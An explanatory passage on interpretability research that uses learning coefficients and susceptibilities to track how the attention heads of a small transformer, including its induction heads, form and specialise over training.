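λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted change in loss, t, halves. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight and rises with the square of its distance from the trained value. Halving t then shrinks the volume of permitted weights by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power of that distance, it is flatter near the trained value and λ is only 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

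The researchers can't compute this volume directly in a transformer. They take many small, partly random steps around the trained weights, changing only the chosen head, and estimate

λ ≈ nβ(average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. The theory assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true values for a transformer either. The researchers trust the order of the heads more than the exact numbers.

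Each of the 16 heads has a curve showing how its coefficient changed over training. K-means grouped these curves by shape and scale, and the groups matched the head types. This is good evidence for the labels, because the coefficient depends on the loss and doesn't use the attention patterns. Within the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values than heads that memorise more multigrams.

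The agreement depends mainly on five heads, because the other 11 share a category defined partly by what they don't do. It also depends on having the whole curve, since a researcher with only the final model would have one value per head and could miss differences in how the heads developed.

The same method can measure a head's complexity on another kind of text by computing the loss on that text instead. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on the training data, but on code from GitHub, head 1.6 had a clearly higher value than head 1.7. This suggested that head 1.6 specialises partly in code. To check, the researchers removed each head and looked at where the predictions got worse. Removing head 1.6 more often worsened predictions involving punctuation, special characters and other structural patterns. The "induction" label is right for both heads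 but leaves out this difference.

Roles changed during training in this model too. The researchers used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only simpler multigrams, and measured each head's coefficient on that text. At step 8,500, the heads that would become previous-token, current-token and induction heads were still helping to predict these multigrams. As the heads took on their final roles, their coefficients on this text fell relative to those on the full training data. The final labels would therefore be misleading for an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

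*Embryology of a Language Model* studies the same model with susceptibilities, which measure how a head responds to a small change in the data. Roughly, the researchers disturb one head's weights and check whether the disturbances that raise the overall loss raise the loss on a particular token more or less than usual. This gives each token a list of 16 numbers, one per head. Tokens with similar lists depend on the heads in similar ways, so a two-dimensional map places them close together.

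The map shows the induction circuit forming during training, which agrees with the behavioural scores for heads 1.6 and 1.7. It also shows a structure for counting spaces that earlier work on the model had not identified. But the map groups tokens, so it doesn't provide a second grouping of the 16 heads alongside the one from the learning-coefficient curves. It supports the induction label more directly than it supports the separate labels for heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.
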